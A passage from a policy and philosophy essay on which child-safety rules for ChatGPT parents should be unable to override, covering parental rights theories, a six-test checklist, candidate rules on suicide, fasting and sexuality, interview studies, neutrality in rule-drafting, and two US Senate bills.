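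Efficacy is also easy to misjudge. Evidence that teenagers come to harm doesn't show that a rule would protect them, because a girl whom ChatGPT refuses may go to a worse source. As for publicity, surveys can show whether most parents accept a rule, but their approval is weak support when the burden falls on other people, such as a small religious minority that most parents may find it easy to overrule.

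### How strong the parents' claim is

The harm threshold rests on the assumption that parents have a claim worth protecting. Philosophers disagree about how strong that claim is. To see how they differ, suppose devout parents want a setting that makes ChatGPT answer their son's religious questions as their church would and decline to describe other religions. A floor item could prevent this by guaranteeing teenagers factual answers about what other people believe.

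The political theorist William Galston would be the most sympathetic to the parents. In *Freedom of Conscience* (2004), he defends *expressive liberty*, a presumption that people may live by their own understanding of what gives life meaning. His *Parents, Government, and Children* (2012) treats raising children as an important part of that liberty. A state that interferes with a fundamental liberty must show that the harm is a real threat, that it is causally linked to the policy, and that the remedy damages the liberty as little as possible. Galston's view permits a short floor, limited to evils that nearly everyone recognises, such as suicide and sexual exploitation, and would probably allow the church setting in part. But Bolagnos, Dumitru and colleagues (2006), in *À propos de The Practice of Liberal Pluralism de William Galston*, a published dialogue with him, stress that his tolerance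 of strict communities depends on a right to leave them. A boy who never learns what other people believe can't make much use of that right, so even Galston might object to the second half of the setting.

Galston also thinks it is worse to force people to profess a belief than to forbid them to act on one. He had in mind schools that made Jehovah's Witnesses' children salute the flag. An assistant has no conscience to violate, so the comparison is loose. Still, a rule that requires ChatGPT to tell a child that a disputed moral doctrine is true interferes more with her upbringing than one that requires it to avoid the subject. By the same reasoning, a guarantee item is easier to justify if it gives a fact or a telephone number than if it gives an endorsement.

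Joel Feinberg's right to an open future gives the child more protection, though how much is unclear. Feinberg argued in 1980 that adults can violate a child's future freedoms before she is able to use them. Someone who cuts off a baby's legs violates her right to walk down the street, even though she can't walk yet. Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child’s Right to an Open Future*, separates three readings of the right:

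- On the strong reading, adults must keep open every option that the grown child might permissibly choose. This would permit an enormous floor, since almost any parental setting closes off something.
- On the moderate reading, they must leave her a reasonable range of options. This would rule out the church setting if the boy had no other way to learn about other religions.
- On the weak reading, they must only let her develop the capacity to choose. This would permit a few items, for instance against manipulation severe enough to damage her judgement.

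Most people who cite Feinberg prefer the moderate reading, but Millum finds nothing in Feinberg's argument that determines which options belong in the range. He also thinks the example of the baby is misleading, because amputation violates a right she already has and takes away a whole capacity rather than one option among many. In a later article, *No right to an open future*, Millum concludes that any sound claims made in the name of that right rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. An author who justifies a floor item by appeal to an "open future" should therefore name the particular interest at stake.

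Matthew Clayton's *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing* (2013) is harder on parents, arguing that they should not enrol their children in any religion or other disputed view of how to live. He reasons that a child may grow up to reject the view, that she will then have a serious complaint that her parents set her aims for her, and that they have adequate ways to raise her without it. The argument applies equally to atheists who bring up their children to reject religion. Clayton would condemn the church setting, but he seems to permit a long floor, because he thinks parents have no moral right to many of the choices that a floor removes.

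But Clayton's argument also limits the company. His book *Independence for Children* says that "parents and others" owe children an upbringing from which they will not later feel alienated. If ChatGPT nudged a religious teenager towards a secular outlook, it would be doing what Clayton says her parents must not do. He makes an exception for justice, because he thinks adults should teach children to respect other people's rights. His argument would therefore allow a rule against helping a teenager torment a classmate, but not one promoting the company's idea of a fulfilling life.

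Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue that children should have parents because they need a loving relationship with particular adults who also have authority over them. As Swift explains in *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion*, parents have the rights that this relationship requires. Swift thinks a father may take his daughter to church so that she knows who he is and what he cares about, but he may not use his authority to direct her towards his faith. This view gives little support to the church setting, because a father doesn't share himself with his son by having a chatbot recite doctrine. It also gives little support to most other parental controls, because family intimacy seldom depends on what a teenager's software may discuss. Swift's account therefore gives parents few grounds for resisting even a floor with many rules.

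Swift borrows the political theorist Shelley Burtt's principle that authority over people should extend only as far as is needed to make up for what they lack. A sixteen-year-old lacks much less than a six-year-old, so both her parents and the company have a weaker claim to direct her.

Clayton and Swift both go further than most parents would accept. Hohl's *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children* (2025) defends a middle position. Parents may try to persuade their children of their own views if they are truthful, welcome questions, don't punish disagreement and let other significant influences reach the child. On this view, ChatGPT might present the church's answers, attributed to the church, but it should not hide everyone else's. Hohl's argument concerns children too young to judge such matters for themselves, and she says readers should not picture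 teenagers, so the case for shielding a fifteen-year-old from other beliefs is presumably weaker still.

Hohl also separates whether parents act wrongly from whether the state may stop them, and the same distinction applies to companies. Even if Clayton and Swift are right about parents, it doesn't follow that OpenAI may enforce their conclusions. Their theories show how many rules a floor could include before it violated parents' rights, but not how many it should include. Whoever writes a floor therefore has a reason to adopt Galston's burden of proof. A rule that prevents a grave harm while restricting liberty only slightly should satisfy all of these philosophers, whereas Galston will see a rule that satisfies only Clayton as an imposition.

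### The child's own interests

The best reply to the critics is that a child is a separate person from her parents. The family whose authority critics say the company is taking includes the frightened girl who wants to call the crisis line, as well as the father who wants to block it. The objection therefore fails whenever it treats the parents' wishes as decisive. Even Galston says that each child's separate existence limits what parents may do.

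The reply doesn't show that OpenAI is good at judging the child's interests, which include freedom. If a restrictive item stops a seventeen-year-old from getting help with a love scene for her novel, it overrides her as well as her parents, and the fact that she is a separate person from them counts against the rule. The reply works best for guarantee items such as the crisis line, which leave the decision to the teenager.

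Doctors already follow a rule of this kind. In *Privacy in Health Care* (2026), the American Academy of Pediatrics tells teenagers that their doctor will keep what they say private unless someone is in immediate danger. A parent can't remove that protection just by asking. In many American states, a teenager can get contraception without her parents' permission, and in most cases she can have a sexually transmitted infection treated without their knowledge. After a sexual assault, all her care can be confidential.

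The Academy's advice limits what doctors reveal to parents. If a gay teenager is thinking of hurting himself, his doctor would tell his parents that he is depressed and needs help, which they need to know to keep him alive, but not that he is gay. The guide also repeatedly encourages teenagers to talk to their parents and offers the doctor's help in doing so.

An assistant could follow the same pattern by helping privately, alerting parents only to serious danger, and telling them only what they need to know about it. OpenAI seems to notify parents about possible eating disorders at a lower threshold than the Academy's standard of an immediate threat. That may be right, since eating disorders develop slowly, but it means a teenager can expect less privacy from ChatGPT on this subject than from her doctor.

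Medical confidentiality gives less support to a company that writes such rules alone. Local law determines what a doctor can keep private, so the guide tells teenagers to ask about the rules where they live. Doctors can also examine a patient and ask questions over several visits, while an assistant may have only a few lines of text. The precedent shows that some protections against parents are reasonable, but not that a software company should choose them.

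### A checklist for floor items

Diekema's conditions, adapted to an assistant and combined with Galston's burden of proof, reduce to six tests.

1. **Serious harm.** The rule protects teenagers from death, injury, lasting damage to health, sexual exploitation or something of similar weight. Offence and wasted time don't count.
2. **Likely harm.** Without the rule, the assistant would significantly raise the risk for some recognisable group of teenagers. A small probability can be enough if the harm is death.
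3. **Good evidence.** There is reason to believe both that the harm occurs and that the rule would reduce it without doing more damage elsewhere. A rule that costs families and teenagers almost nothing needs less evidence than one that costs them a lot.
4. **Parents unable to serve as the safeguard.** They don't know about the danger, can't act in time, or are the danger.
5. **No milder setting that would do.** A default, a warning or a notice to parents would leave much of the harm in place.
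6. **Wording narrow enough to apply.** Two people who read the same conversation would usually agree on whether the rule covers it, and the family's religion would make no difference to their answer.

A proposal that fails any of the first three tests does not belong in the floor, though a company may still offer it as an option. One that fails the fourth or fifth should be a default that parents can change. One that fails only the sixth needs redrafting.

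OpenAI's limits on firearms information are hard to justify under the fifth test. A switch letting a linked parent allow lessons in safe handling would help the hunting family and leave the limits in place for everyone else. There may be a good reason not to offer the switch, such as parents who would approve it carelessly, but OpenAI should have to state that reason.

### Eight candidates

The table applies the six tests to eight possible rules. "Disputed" marks an answer on which reasonable judges would differ.

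| Candidate rule | Serious harm | Likely harm | Good evidence | Parents can't be the safeguard | No milder setting | Narrow wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sexual roleplay with a minor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Floor |
| No instructions for suicide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Floor |
| A helpline for a child who reports abuse at home | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Floor |
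| No encouragement of extreme dieting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes | Disputed | Floor, with careful wording |
| Frank information on contraception | Yes | If she is having sex | Yes | Often | Disputed | Yes | Floor for direct questions, default for the rest |
| Affirming a teenager's same-sex attraction | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Often | Disputed | No | Split into narrower rules |
| No claims of machine consciousness | Disputed | Disputed | Weak | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Default, or a rule for all users |
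| No homework shortcuts | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | No | No | No | Default |

The ban on sexual roleplay passes mainly because few parents have a decent reason to allow such roleplay for a fourteen-year-old, and a parent who is keen to allow it may be the person she needs protection from. Judges will disagree about romance, because a kiss in a school play is harmless but months of devotion from a chatbot may not be. The ban should therefore cover only sexual roleplay, and a ban on romantic roleplay should have to pass the tests separately.

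A rule against suicide methods also blocks little that children need, as long as it covers only instructions. A student writing about *Romeo and Juliet* needs to mention poison but doesn't need to know the dose. Some judges would let a seventeen-year-old chemistry student learn which household substances are lethal, and others would refuse because another seventeen-year-old could use the same answer to die by suicide. The cautious judges have the better case, since death is irreversible and the chemistry student can ask a teacher.

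For the helpline, the fourth test is decisive, because the parents may be the danger. It is hard to say what counts as a report of abuse. A boy may describe a smack that is legal where he lives, or a punishment that his church approves of and his teacher would not. The rule can have a low trigger if it only provides a number, since offering it by mistake does little harm. Telling the boy that his parents are abusers could do a lot of harm, so the assistant should need much clearer evidence before saying so, or leave that judgment to the person who answers the telephone.

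On dieting, Diekema's generality condition helps with the fifteen-year-old who wants to fast for Ramadan. Only the likely result of the fast matters, so her religion is neither an excuse nor a warning sign. If she is healthy and eats properly at night, she is not at significant risk of serious harm and ChatGPT should help her. A history of anorexia changes the answer, however sincere she is. ChatGPT could ask about her health first, though some people will think this prudent and others will find it insulting to the many healthy girls who fast. The question is easier to defend if ChatGPT also asks it when a wrestler wants to stop eating before a weigh-in.

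People who agree that pregnancy at fifteen can change a girl's life still disagree about contraception. A girl who is hiding a boyfriend can't rely on her parents for advice, and according to the Academy's guidance, many American states already let her get contraception without their permission. This supports guaranteeing that ChatGPT will answer accurately when she asks how to avoid pregnancy or infection, but not that it will raise the subject during her biology homework. Parents could reasonably be allowed to stop it from raising the subject. A judge who follows Galston might let them switch off answers to direct questions too, at least where the law gives parents more say. But the girls whose parents would do so may be the ones with nobody else to ask.

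A rule against homework shortcuts does not belong in the floor, even if copying does lasting damage to a teenager's education. Parents and teachers can look at the worksheet and ask her to explain it, and study mode is already available as a setting. It is also hard to word a rule that separates a shortcut from an explanation.

Whether the floor should bar assistants from claiming to be conscious is harder to decide than it seems. Any harm would come mostly through attachment, as when a lonely boy stays up with a chatbot because he thinks it will miss him. Judges who think such attachments are common and damaging will want a rule that parents can't remove. Others will say that parents can notice when a boy never sees his friends, and that a family may hold its own views about minds. A narrower ban on telling teenagers that the assistant will suffer if they leave would deal with the most worrying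 cases and have a better chance of passing. Some may also argue that honesty requires a company not to let its product claim feelings without good grounds, but that argument applies equally to adults, so it belongs in the rules for all users.

Same-sex attraction is the hardest of the eight, because "affirming" can mean several things. An assistant might refrain from shaming a gay teenager, tell him that nothing is wrong with him, or tell him that same-sex relationships are morally good and his church is mistaken. A rule against shaming passes the tests fairly well, since contempt from a trusted source could do real damage to a frightened boy, and his parents may be the people he is afraid of. They remain free to tell him what their faith teaches. A rule that requires ChatGPT to tell him his church is mistaken fails, both on Galston's view of compelled professions and on Clayton's view, which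 counts controversial conceptions of sexuality among the ideals that adults should not press on children.

Many doctors would consider the remaining sentence, "nothing is wrong with you", plain health information, but some religious parents would hear a moral verdict. Swift observes that children who know their parents think homosexuality wicked may find it harder to live a life that is right for them, which is a reason to let the boy hear the sentence from someone. ChatGPT could tell him that being attracted to other boys is not an illness, which answers the medical question and leaves the religious one to him and his family. Some parents would still object, and some gay adults would say they needed to hear more than that at fifteen.

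## Wording rules for families that disagree

Some parents would object if ChatGPT told their gay son that nothing is wrong with him, and others would object if it didn't. Safety rules that parents cannot switch off have to serve both groups, so the wording of the rules matters almost as much as their content. Three recent interview studies give an idea of what families disagree about.

### What parents told researchers

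For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight American parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology. Both groups read excerpts from real conversations between young people and chatbots on Character.ai, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. Parents tended to ask whether a reply fitted the family's morals and would keep the family close. The experts asked whether it would help a teenager develop, so they liked replies that offered several points of view and invited reflection.

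Many of the parents' objections had nothing to do with explicit content. One mother disliked a scene that resembled cheating because she had tried to teach her children to value committed relationships. A filter for sexual language would have let that scene through. To illustrate how experts and parents can disagree, the researchers say that experts may find an affirming reply about same-sex attraction supportive, while more conservative parents may find it harmful. The example doesn't show how many of the parents held that view.

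Some of the disagreement was about danger rather than values, so two people with the same values could want different rules. Parents often rated a conversation as high risk after a single mention of suicide or flirtation, whereas experts looked for repetition.

Religion was much more prominent in Saudi Arabia. For *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth*, Alzahrani and Sharma (2026) interviewed eight young people aged 7 to 17, 13 parents and ten teachers, and collected about 2,000 posts and comments from Reddit and X. Parents and teachers complained that chatbots misread religious teaching, and they wanted control over which topics a child could discuss. One X user said ChatGPT had answered that drinking water is permitted during the Ramadan fast, which is wrong. A Reddit user said it had altered a verse of the Qur'an.

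One Saudi parent let her children look up religious questions on Google but not on ChatGPT. She reasoned that a page of conflicting links confuses children and sends them back to their parents, while a chatbot gives them one fluent answer. Even a correct answer could therefore displace her. Another mother said her child had asked ChatGPT whether men are in charge of women, and it had answered yes. The researchers found this troubling, but some religious families would want exactly that answer.

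Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play*, asked ten American parents about a hypothetical chatbot that joins in children's make-believe. Seven wanted strong protections built into it, and nine felt they would still have to make it safe themselves, for instance by choosing settings and monitoring play. All ten also wanted the chatbot to be appropriate, which they treated as separate from safety, but their ideas of what was appropriate varied. One mother didn't let her daughter say even fake swear words. Some parents wanted the chatbot to play another child, and others preferred a responsible adult.

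These samples are too small and too unusual to show how common any view is. Nine of the ten parents in the pretend-play study had graduate degrees, and most of their children were under 13. The interviewers had also mentioned parental control when they described the product, which may have prompted parents to ask for it. Even in a random sample of ten, seven out of ten would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 35% to 93% of parents. Small samples also often miss minority views. If one parent in twenty holds a view, about two-thirds of random samples of eight parents would include nobody who holds it.

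The Saudi researchers recruited through acquaintances and word of mouth, and they often couldn't tell whether a child, a parent or a teacher had written a post. In the American companion study, anyone who was both a parent and an expert counted as an expert, so its comparison of parents with experts is partly a comparison among parents. That study also included no teenagers' views.

Interviews are good at revealing objections that a drafter had not thought of. When a parent explains why a reply offended her, she shows that the rule behind it can carry a meaning its author didn't intend, even if few other parents agree with her. The drafter can then test the next draft against her complaint. Deciding how much weight to give it would take a survey and an argument about whose objections count.

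### Neutral aims and unequal effects

When parents complain that a rule isn't neutral, they may mean that it lacks *neutrality of aim* or *neutrality of effect*. A rule is neutral in aim if the case for it doesn't assume that one way of life is better than another, and neutral in effect if it burdens different ways of life equally.

Suppose a rule that parents cannot switch off forbids ChatGPT to plan any fast longer than 12 hours for a teenager. The drafter wants to protect teenagers' growth and prevent fainting, so the aim is religiously neutral. But when Ramadan falls in summer, the rule would interfere with a Muslim girl's fast every day for a month. It would affect a Jewish boy once a year, at Yom Kippur, and would not affect a Catholic who gives up chocolate for Lent.

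If the drafter exempted religious fasts to even out the burden, the rule would treat a secular teenager who fasts for charity worse than a religious one and give less protection to religious girls with anorexia. Any other adjustment would also shift the burden. This is why philosophers have mostly given up on neutrality of effect. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), a paper on conflicting goals in responsible AI, John Rawls thought it impossible because institutions such as schools inevitably favour some outlooks over others. *Lecture I* (2024), on how algorithms govern people, also calls it unattainable, but says that neutrality in the justification of rules remains a widely shared goal.

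Unequal effects still matter, though. Another philosopher, Joseph Raz, held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, so one wording can be more neutral than another. If two wordings protect teenagers about equally well, the drafter should choose the one that burdens particular families less. The drafter should therefore reject a 12-hour limit if a question about the girl's health would protect her just as well.

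A company also shouldn't answer a complaint about effects by pointing to its aims. *Algorithmic neutrality* (2023) gives the example of a hiring program that involves no values about social groups but can still disadvantage some of them through how it weighs qualifications. The paper also observes that technology companies often use neutrality as a shield against criticism. A company may be right that its fasting rule never mentions religion, but that doesn't help the Muslim girl.

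### The reply that no floor is value-free

Defenders of a floor may reply to critics that nobody could write one that doesn't depend on values, and that leaving a matter out is also a choice. If the floor has no rule against shaming gay teenagers, the company has decided to leave that protection to settings and training. If ChatGPT changes the subject whenever a boy mentions that he likes other boys, he may well conclude that there is something shameful about it, even though researchers sometimes count refusing or avoiding a question as a way to approximate neutrality.

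The harm threshold itself depends on values. Some parents sincerely believe that their daughter would lose eternal life if she lost her faith, and that this would be worse than any illness. A floor that covers injury, illness and exploitation doesn't protect her from that, and no likely floor will. The drafter may never say that these parents are wrong, but she has written the list of harms as if they were.

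The reply is right about this, and critics should stop asking for a floor without values. They can still ask for neutrality of aim, which limits the values a drafter may rely on. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) allows that neutrality in how rules are justified may be possible, if one accepts that it rests on particular values, such as tolerance. Parents of almost every faith and of none want their daughter alive and unexploited, and a ban on suicide instructions needs no further premise. A rule that made ChatGPT tell her chastity is outdated would need a view about how to live that many of those parents reject.

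The fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't excuse every kind. A history teacher has to choose which events to cover, and her choices will affect what her pupils think, but that doesn't entitle her to tell them how to vote.

The drafter should write down the values each rule depends on, and drop or narrow any rule that depends on a contested value. A father who thinks apostasy is the gravest harm will still find the list of harms badly incomplete, and a parent who rejects tolerance will not accept the reasons for the list. The company should tell such parents plainly that the child-safety rules override their wishes, rather than claim to take no position.

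Neutrality also has a practical purpose. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) argues that the point of neutrality is to keep the trust of both sides in a conflict. A family that decides ChatGPT is hostile to its religion may forbid it, and the daughter then loses the crisis line along with everything else. But the paper also cites the *hostile media effect*, the tendency of people with strong views to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, so even a well-drafted floor will draw some complaints. Complaints from both sides don't prove that the floor is fair, either, since a rule can be unfair to two groups at once.

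### Five drafting methods

The table shows five ways to remove a contested value from a rule. The rules are invented, except for the first "before" rule, which follows OpenAI's phrase about secrets.

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name behaviours, not viewpoints | Do not help a teenager hide unsafe behaviour from caregivers. | Do not help a teenager hide self-harm, an eating disorder, drug use or sexual contact with an adult from caregivers. |
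| Separate informing, endorsing and urging | Support teenagers' choices about sex. | Answer direct questions about preventing pregnancy and infection accurately. Do not pronounce on whether sex before marriage is right. |
| Attribute a family's teaching | Do not repeat religious teachings that could make a teenager feel judged. | If a teenager asks what their religion or family teaches, describe it accurately, as that religion's or family's teaching. |
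| Move contested topics into settings | Do not discuss religious rulings with minors. | Let parents choose whether ChatGPT compares several views, explains the family's tradition first, or refers questions about rulings to the family. |
| Reverse the moral slant | Encourage teenagers to question strict religious rules at home. | Do not press a teenager to adopt or give up a religion or moral outlook. |

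**Naming specific behaviours** spares the people applying the rule from having to decide which secrets are unsafe. The floor then doesn't cover a boy's loss of faith or his sexuality, so ChatGPT can treat his questions about them like any other request for advice. The rule covers a girl's secret boyfriend if he is thirty and sleeping with her, but not if he is her own age. But a list leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Drafters can add "or anything else likely to cause serious physical injury", which is vaguer but still doesn't cover beliefs. They should also make an exception for cases where the caregiver is the danger.

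ChatGPT can **inform**, **endorse** or **urge**. It informs when it writes "Condoms reduce the risk of infection", endorses when it writes "There is nothing wrong with sex before marriage", and urges when it writes "You should tell him you're ready". Rules that parents cannot switch off can guarantee the information about condoms to a girl who asks, because she can use it whatever she or her parents believe. The rules shouldn't require ChatGPT to endorse either side of a disputed moral question, so it shouldn't have to tell her that sex before marriage is fine or that it is a sin. They can require urging when someone is in danger, since very few families would want "Call an ambulance" softened.

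The distinction is less clear in practice, because selecting facts can amount to endorsement. An answer about contraception that mentions only failure rates is accurate but clearly steers the reader. The drafter can reduce this problem, though not remove it, by requiring ChatGPT to include the facts a nurse would normally give.

**Attribution** lets ChatGPT explain a doctrine without adopting or hiding it. If a Catholic boy asks what his church teaches about homosexuality, or whether all Christians agree, ChatGPT should answer directly. But the Saudi complaints show that attribution isn't enough. Attributing an invented ruling to Islam is worse than saying nothing, because the child may act on it. On questions of religious law, ChatGPT should say when it is unsure or when scholars differ, and suggest asking someone qualified.

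One participant in the companion study suggested that when gender or sexuality comes up, an assistant could ask, "What does your family think?" She worried that contradicting parents outright could put a child at risk. This is a good question for many teenagers. But a boy who is afraid of his father already knows the answer, and may take the question as a hint to talk to him. His parents may also be able to read the chat. Alzahrani and Sharma found that Saudi families often share one account to save money, and one mother learned from the chat history that other children were bullying her child. The floor should therefore allow ChatGPT to ask the question but not require it.

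**Settings** suit topics where families differ and a wrong choice is unlikely to cause serious harm. OpenAI says it already has fewer hard rules than defaults. As a rough guide, most of what the pretend-play parents called safety belongs in the floor, and most of what they called appropriateness belongs in settings.

Parents can only use a setting they understand. Participants told Yu and colleagues that labels such as "Level 1" would be useless, and that each level should come with five to ten concrete examples. For romantic stories, the examples might include holding hands at the first level and a kiss at the second. Participants also expected neighbours to choose differently and saw nothing wrong with that.

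Settings also have drawbacks. The Saudi researchers warn that if adults rule out religious questions altogether, children may take them elsewhere online without guidance. So even the strictest option should produce a reply. ChatGPT could tell the child that her family prefers to discuss religious rulings with her, which is true and lets her know whom to ask. No option should let parents make ChatGPT lie to her. And because every new setting adds to parents' work, the default has to be one that most families could accept without ever opening the settings page.

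**Reversing the slant** means swapping the moral outlooks in a rule and asking whether the drafter would still accept it. A drafter who likes "Encourage teenagers to question strict religious rules at home" can test it against "Encourage teenagers to question permissive secular rules at home". If the second version strikes her as meddling, the first probably strikes other people the same way. The version in the table passes this test because it protects children from religious and atheist families equally against pressure to adopt the other outlook.

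When the drafter reverses a rule to test its wording, she must hold the facts about harm constant. A ban on encouraging teenagers to starve themselves doesn't need a matching ban on encouraging them to eat regular meals, because only starvation kills people. It also helps if someone from the other side writes the reversed version, since people are bad at imagining what would offend them if they held different beliefs. Reversal tests only the text of the rule. A separate audit, the matched-prompt test, compares the assistant's answers to both families to check whether it treats them alike.

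### A new rule on disordered eating

The rule against encouraging disordered eating is harder to redraft, because naming behaviours can make it worse. The Canadian Paediatric Society reports that researchers consistently class prolonged fasting and skipped meals as dangerous or extreme dieting, along with vomiting and laxatives. A drafter who copied that list might write:

*Do not encourage or assist disordered eating, including prolonged fasting, skipping meals, vomiting or using laxatives.*

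This names behaviours, mentions no religion and has a neutral aim. Taken literally, it also forbids ChatGPT to help a healthy girl with Ramadan. Part of what went wrong is that the list lost its context. The Society was describing what people do to control their weight, and it uses "disordered eating" for *dieting* that puts someone at considerable risk without meeting the criteria for an eating disorder. A fast undertaken for God isn't dieting, though it can still be dangerous. A better rule would deal with weight control and dangerous fasting separately:

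1. Do not help a user under 18 to lose weight or change their body shape by fasting, skipping meals, vomiting, or taking laxatives or diet pills.
2. Help with other fasts, religious or not, if nothing suggests that the user is unwell and they will eat and drink enough outside the fasting hours. Do not call such a fast a disorder or ask the user to justify it.
3. Before planning a fast that lasts a whole day or recurs over several days, ask every user once whether they have had an eating disorder or have a condition that makes fasting risky.
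4. If the answer is yes, or the user reports fainting, vomiting or rapid weight loss, do not plan the fast, whatever the reason for it. Explain the risk, advise them to see a doctor, and give emergency advice if they are in immediate danger.
5. Give health advice as health advice, not as a religious ruling.

The new wording is longer than the old, but the extra length is useful. OpenAI says that unclear policies lead to gaps in protection, inconsistent enforcement or overly broad filtering, and the old wording makes the last two more likely.

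The healthy fifteen-year-old now gets one question about her health and then a plan for her two meals, with no paragraph about anorexia. A boy who is fasting for a day to raise money for charity gets the same treatment. A wrestler who wants to stop eating before a weigh-in doesn't get help with his fast, because he is doing it to lose weight. If a girl says she is fasting for Ramadan and also hopes to get thinner, ChatGPT can plan full meals for her but shouldn't help her eat less at night.

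The rule treats a wish to lose weight as evidence of risk, because that wish drives many teenagers to eat less and less. Someone could object that this makes the rule depend on motives, which Diekema's generality condition seems to exclude, but the rule doesn't rank the wrestler's reasons below the Muslim girl's. It treats religion as evidence of neither risk nor safety. The Canadian Paediatric Society lists religion among the things that may influence how adolescents feel about their bodies, so a drafter can't assume that devout girls are safe, and the third clause applies to everyone.

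The fourth clause covers the girl who is fasting against her will and feels faint by noon. The fifth addresses complaints like the one about water. "Drink something if you feel faint" is sensible medical advice, but a model that prioritizes safety could easily say "your fast allows you to drink water" instead, which is a false statement about Islam. The model could accurately add that Islam exempts people who are ill from fasting. Because this is part of the family's own teaching, it may persuade her parents more readily than a warning from a software company.

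The new wording still does not protect a girl who hides her illness. Suppose a girl with undiagnosed anorexia tells ChatGPT that she is fasting for Ramadan, answers no to the health question and asks for an ordinary plan with two good meals. ChatGPT provides it, as the second clause requires. She shows the plan to her mother, who is reassured, and then throws most of the food away.

The old wording would have done slightly better here. A refusal wouldn't have stopped her from fasting, because her whole family is fasting and she can find out when the sun sets without ChatGPT. But she wouldn't have had the plan to show her mother, and she might have read a warning that applied to her. The old wording would also have made ChatGPT refuse every healthy Muslim girl who asked. Asking more health questions wouldn't help much, since she would lie in those answers too. OpenAI could offer parents a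 setting to tell ChatGPT about a history of eating disorders, so that the fourth clause applies whatever the teenager says. That would protect a girl whose parents know she has been ill, but this girl's parents don't know.

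## Floors written by companies and floors written into law

Any wording of the fasting rule will sometimes fail either the girl who hides her anorexia or the healthy girls who only want to keep Ramadan, and whoever writes the rule has to choose which. OpenAI's staff make that choice for ChatGPT. American legislators have begun to make some of these choices, but parents who distrust OpenAI won't necessarily prefer the legislators' decisions.

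### What a company knows, and whom it asks

A company can change a floor much faster than a legislature can. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raine family sued it in 2025. California has since passed a law named after their son, but most of it takes effect in July 2027, about two years after he died. OpenAI can also look at conversations in which a rule went wrong, which is evidence legislators lack. If a fasting rule made ChatGPT refuse to help healthy Muslim girls, the company could notice within days and rewrite the rule, while a statute with the same fault might stay in force for years.

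The company can weaken a protection just as fast. OpenAI needed no outside approval to make training on teenagers' chats the default.

Fear of lawsuits and the wish to keep teenagers as customers give a company little reason to worry about a small religious minority, which is unlikely to sue and buys few subscriptions.

OpenAI takes outside advice. It had the American Psychological Association review a draft of the Under-18 Principles, and in October 2025 it announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose eight members work in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. The council advises on what healthy use of AI looks like, but OpenAI said it remained responsible for its own decisions. As far as the company has announced, neither body can add or block a rule, and OpenAI doesn't have to publish their advice.

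Advice of this kind is valuable on questions of fact, such as whether terms of endearment make a lonely boy more attached to a chatbot. But a psychologist has no special authority on whether his parents may accept that risk. Experts also have their own outlook, which differed from the parents' in Yu and colleagues' interviews. Giving the council a veto would therefore move some authority from OpenAI to psychologists rather than to families.

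### Can an unhappy family go elsewhere?

Defenders of company floors can answer that families who dislike ChatGPT's rules can choose another assistant, whereas they can't opt out of a law.

Teenagers have fewer assistants to choose from than adults do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, notes that Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use its assistant, Claude, and that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot exclude children under 13. The products open to teenagers also differ. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a think tank whose donors include technology companies. Its paper *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* reports that Meta lets teenagers talk to its AI characters if a parent approves. Parents who want an AI companion for a lonely teenager may therefore find one at Meta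 but not at OpenAI.

A parent with some technical skill can also download an open model and write its instructions. Such a model may come with few protections, so a family that switched to one only for help with rifle safety could also lose referrals to a crisis line.

Some assistants are made for religious families, but they may depend on the company the family was trying to leave. Text With Jesus, an app from the Los Angeles company Catloaf Software, lets people message an AI that answers as Jesus or another biblical figure. The app is built on OpenAI's models. Catloaf can instruct the model to quote scripture and stay in character, but those instructions have only developer-level authority, so OpenAI's root and system rules override them. The model also keeps whatever behavior OpenAI trained into it, including how it tends to respond when a boy asks about homosexuality.

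The Under-18 Principles may not come with the model. OpenAI applies them to users it knows or estimates to be teenagers, and in another company's app it may be unable to tell how old the user is. The family could keep the rules OpenAI applies to everyone but lose the ones that protect teenagers, including some it liked. If Catloaf switched to another supplier, that supplier's rules would come with the model.

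The reply also depends on treating the family as a single customer. If a father drops ChatGPT because it gave his daughter a crisis line, his choice deprives her of the number. Switching products is a good remedy for a restriction that the whole household dislikes, but a poor one for a dispute about a guarantee item, which exists for cases where parent and child want different things.

Families can avoid a rule by switching products only if another product doesn't have it. ITIF wants AI companies to develop shared baseline standards on matters such as emotional dependency and self-harm. These would help children whose parents happen to pick a product with weak safeguards, but families could no longer avoid a baseline rule by switching. A statute likewise prevents families from avoiding its rules by switching between the companies it covers.

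### Two bills in Congress

Two bills before the US Senate would divide authority between parents and the state in nearly opposite ways. The GUARD Act would bar minors from *AI companions*, chatbots that simulate friendship or another personal relationship. The CHATBOT Act would start a minor's settings at their strictest and let parents relax them. The table describes the CHATBOT Act as introduced in April 2026, except where it mentions the committee's version.

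| | GUARD Act | CHATBOT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Ted Cruz (Republican), Brian Schatz (Democrat) |
| Access for minors | No AI companions under 18 | Under 13, only through a family account; from 13 to 17, only with a parent's consent |
| What parents can change | Nothing about the ban | Time limits, rewards, notifications, purchases, unprompted messages, memory |
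| What parents can't change | The ban, and penalties for sexual content or encouraging violence | A ban on targeted advertising; in the committee's version, also duties on obscene content and suicide |
| Age checks | For every user | Not required |
| Progress | Through committee in April 2026 | Through committee, in amended form |

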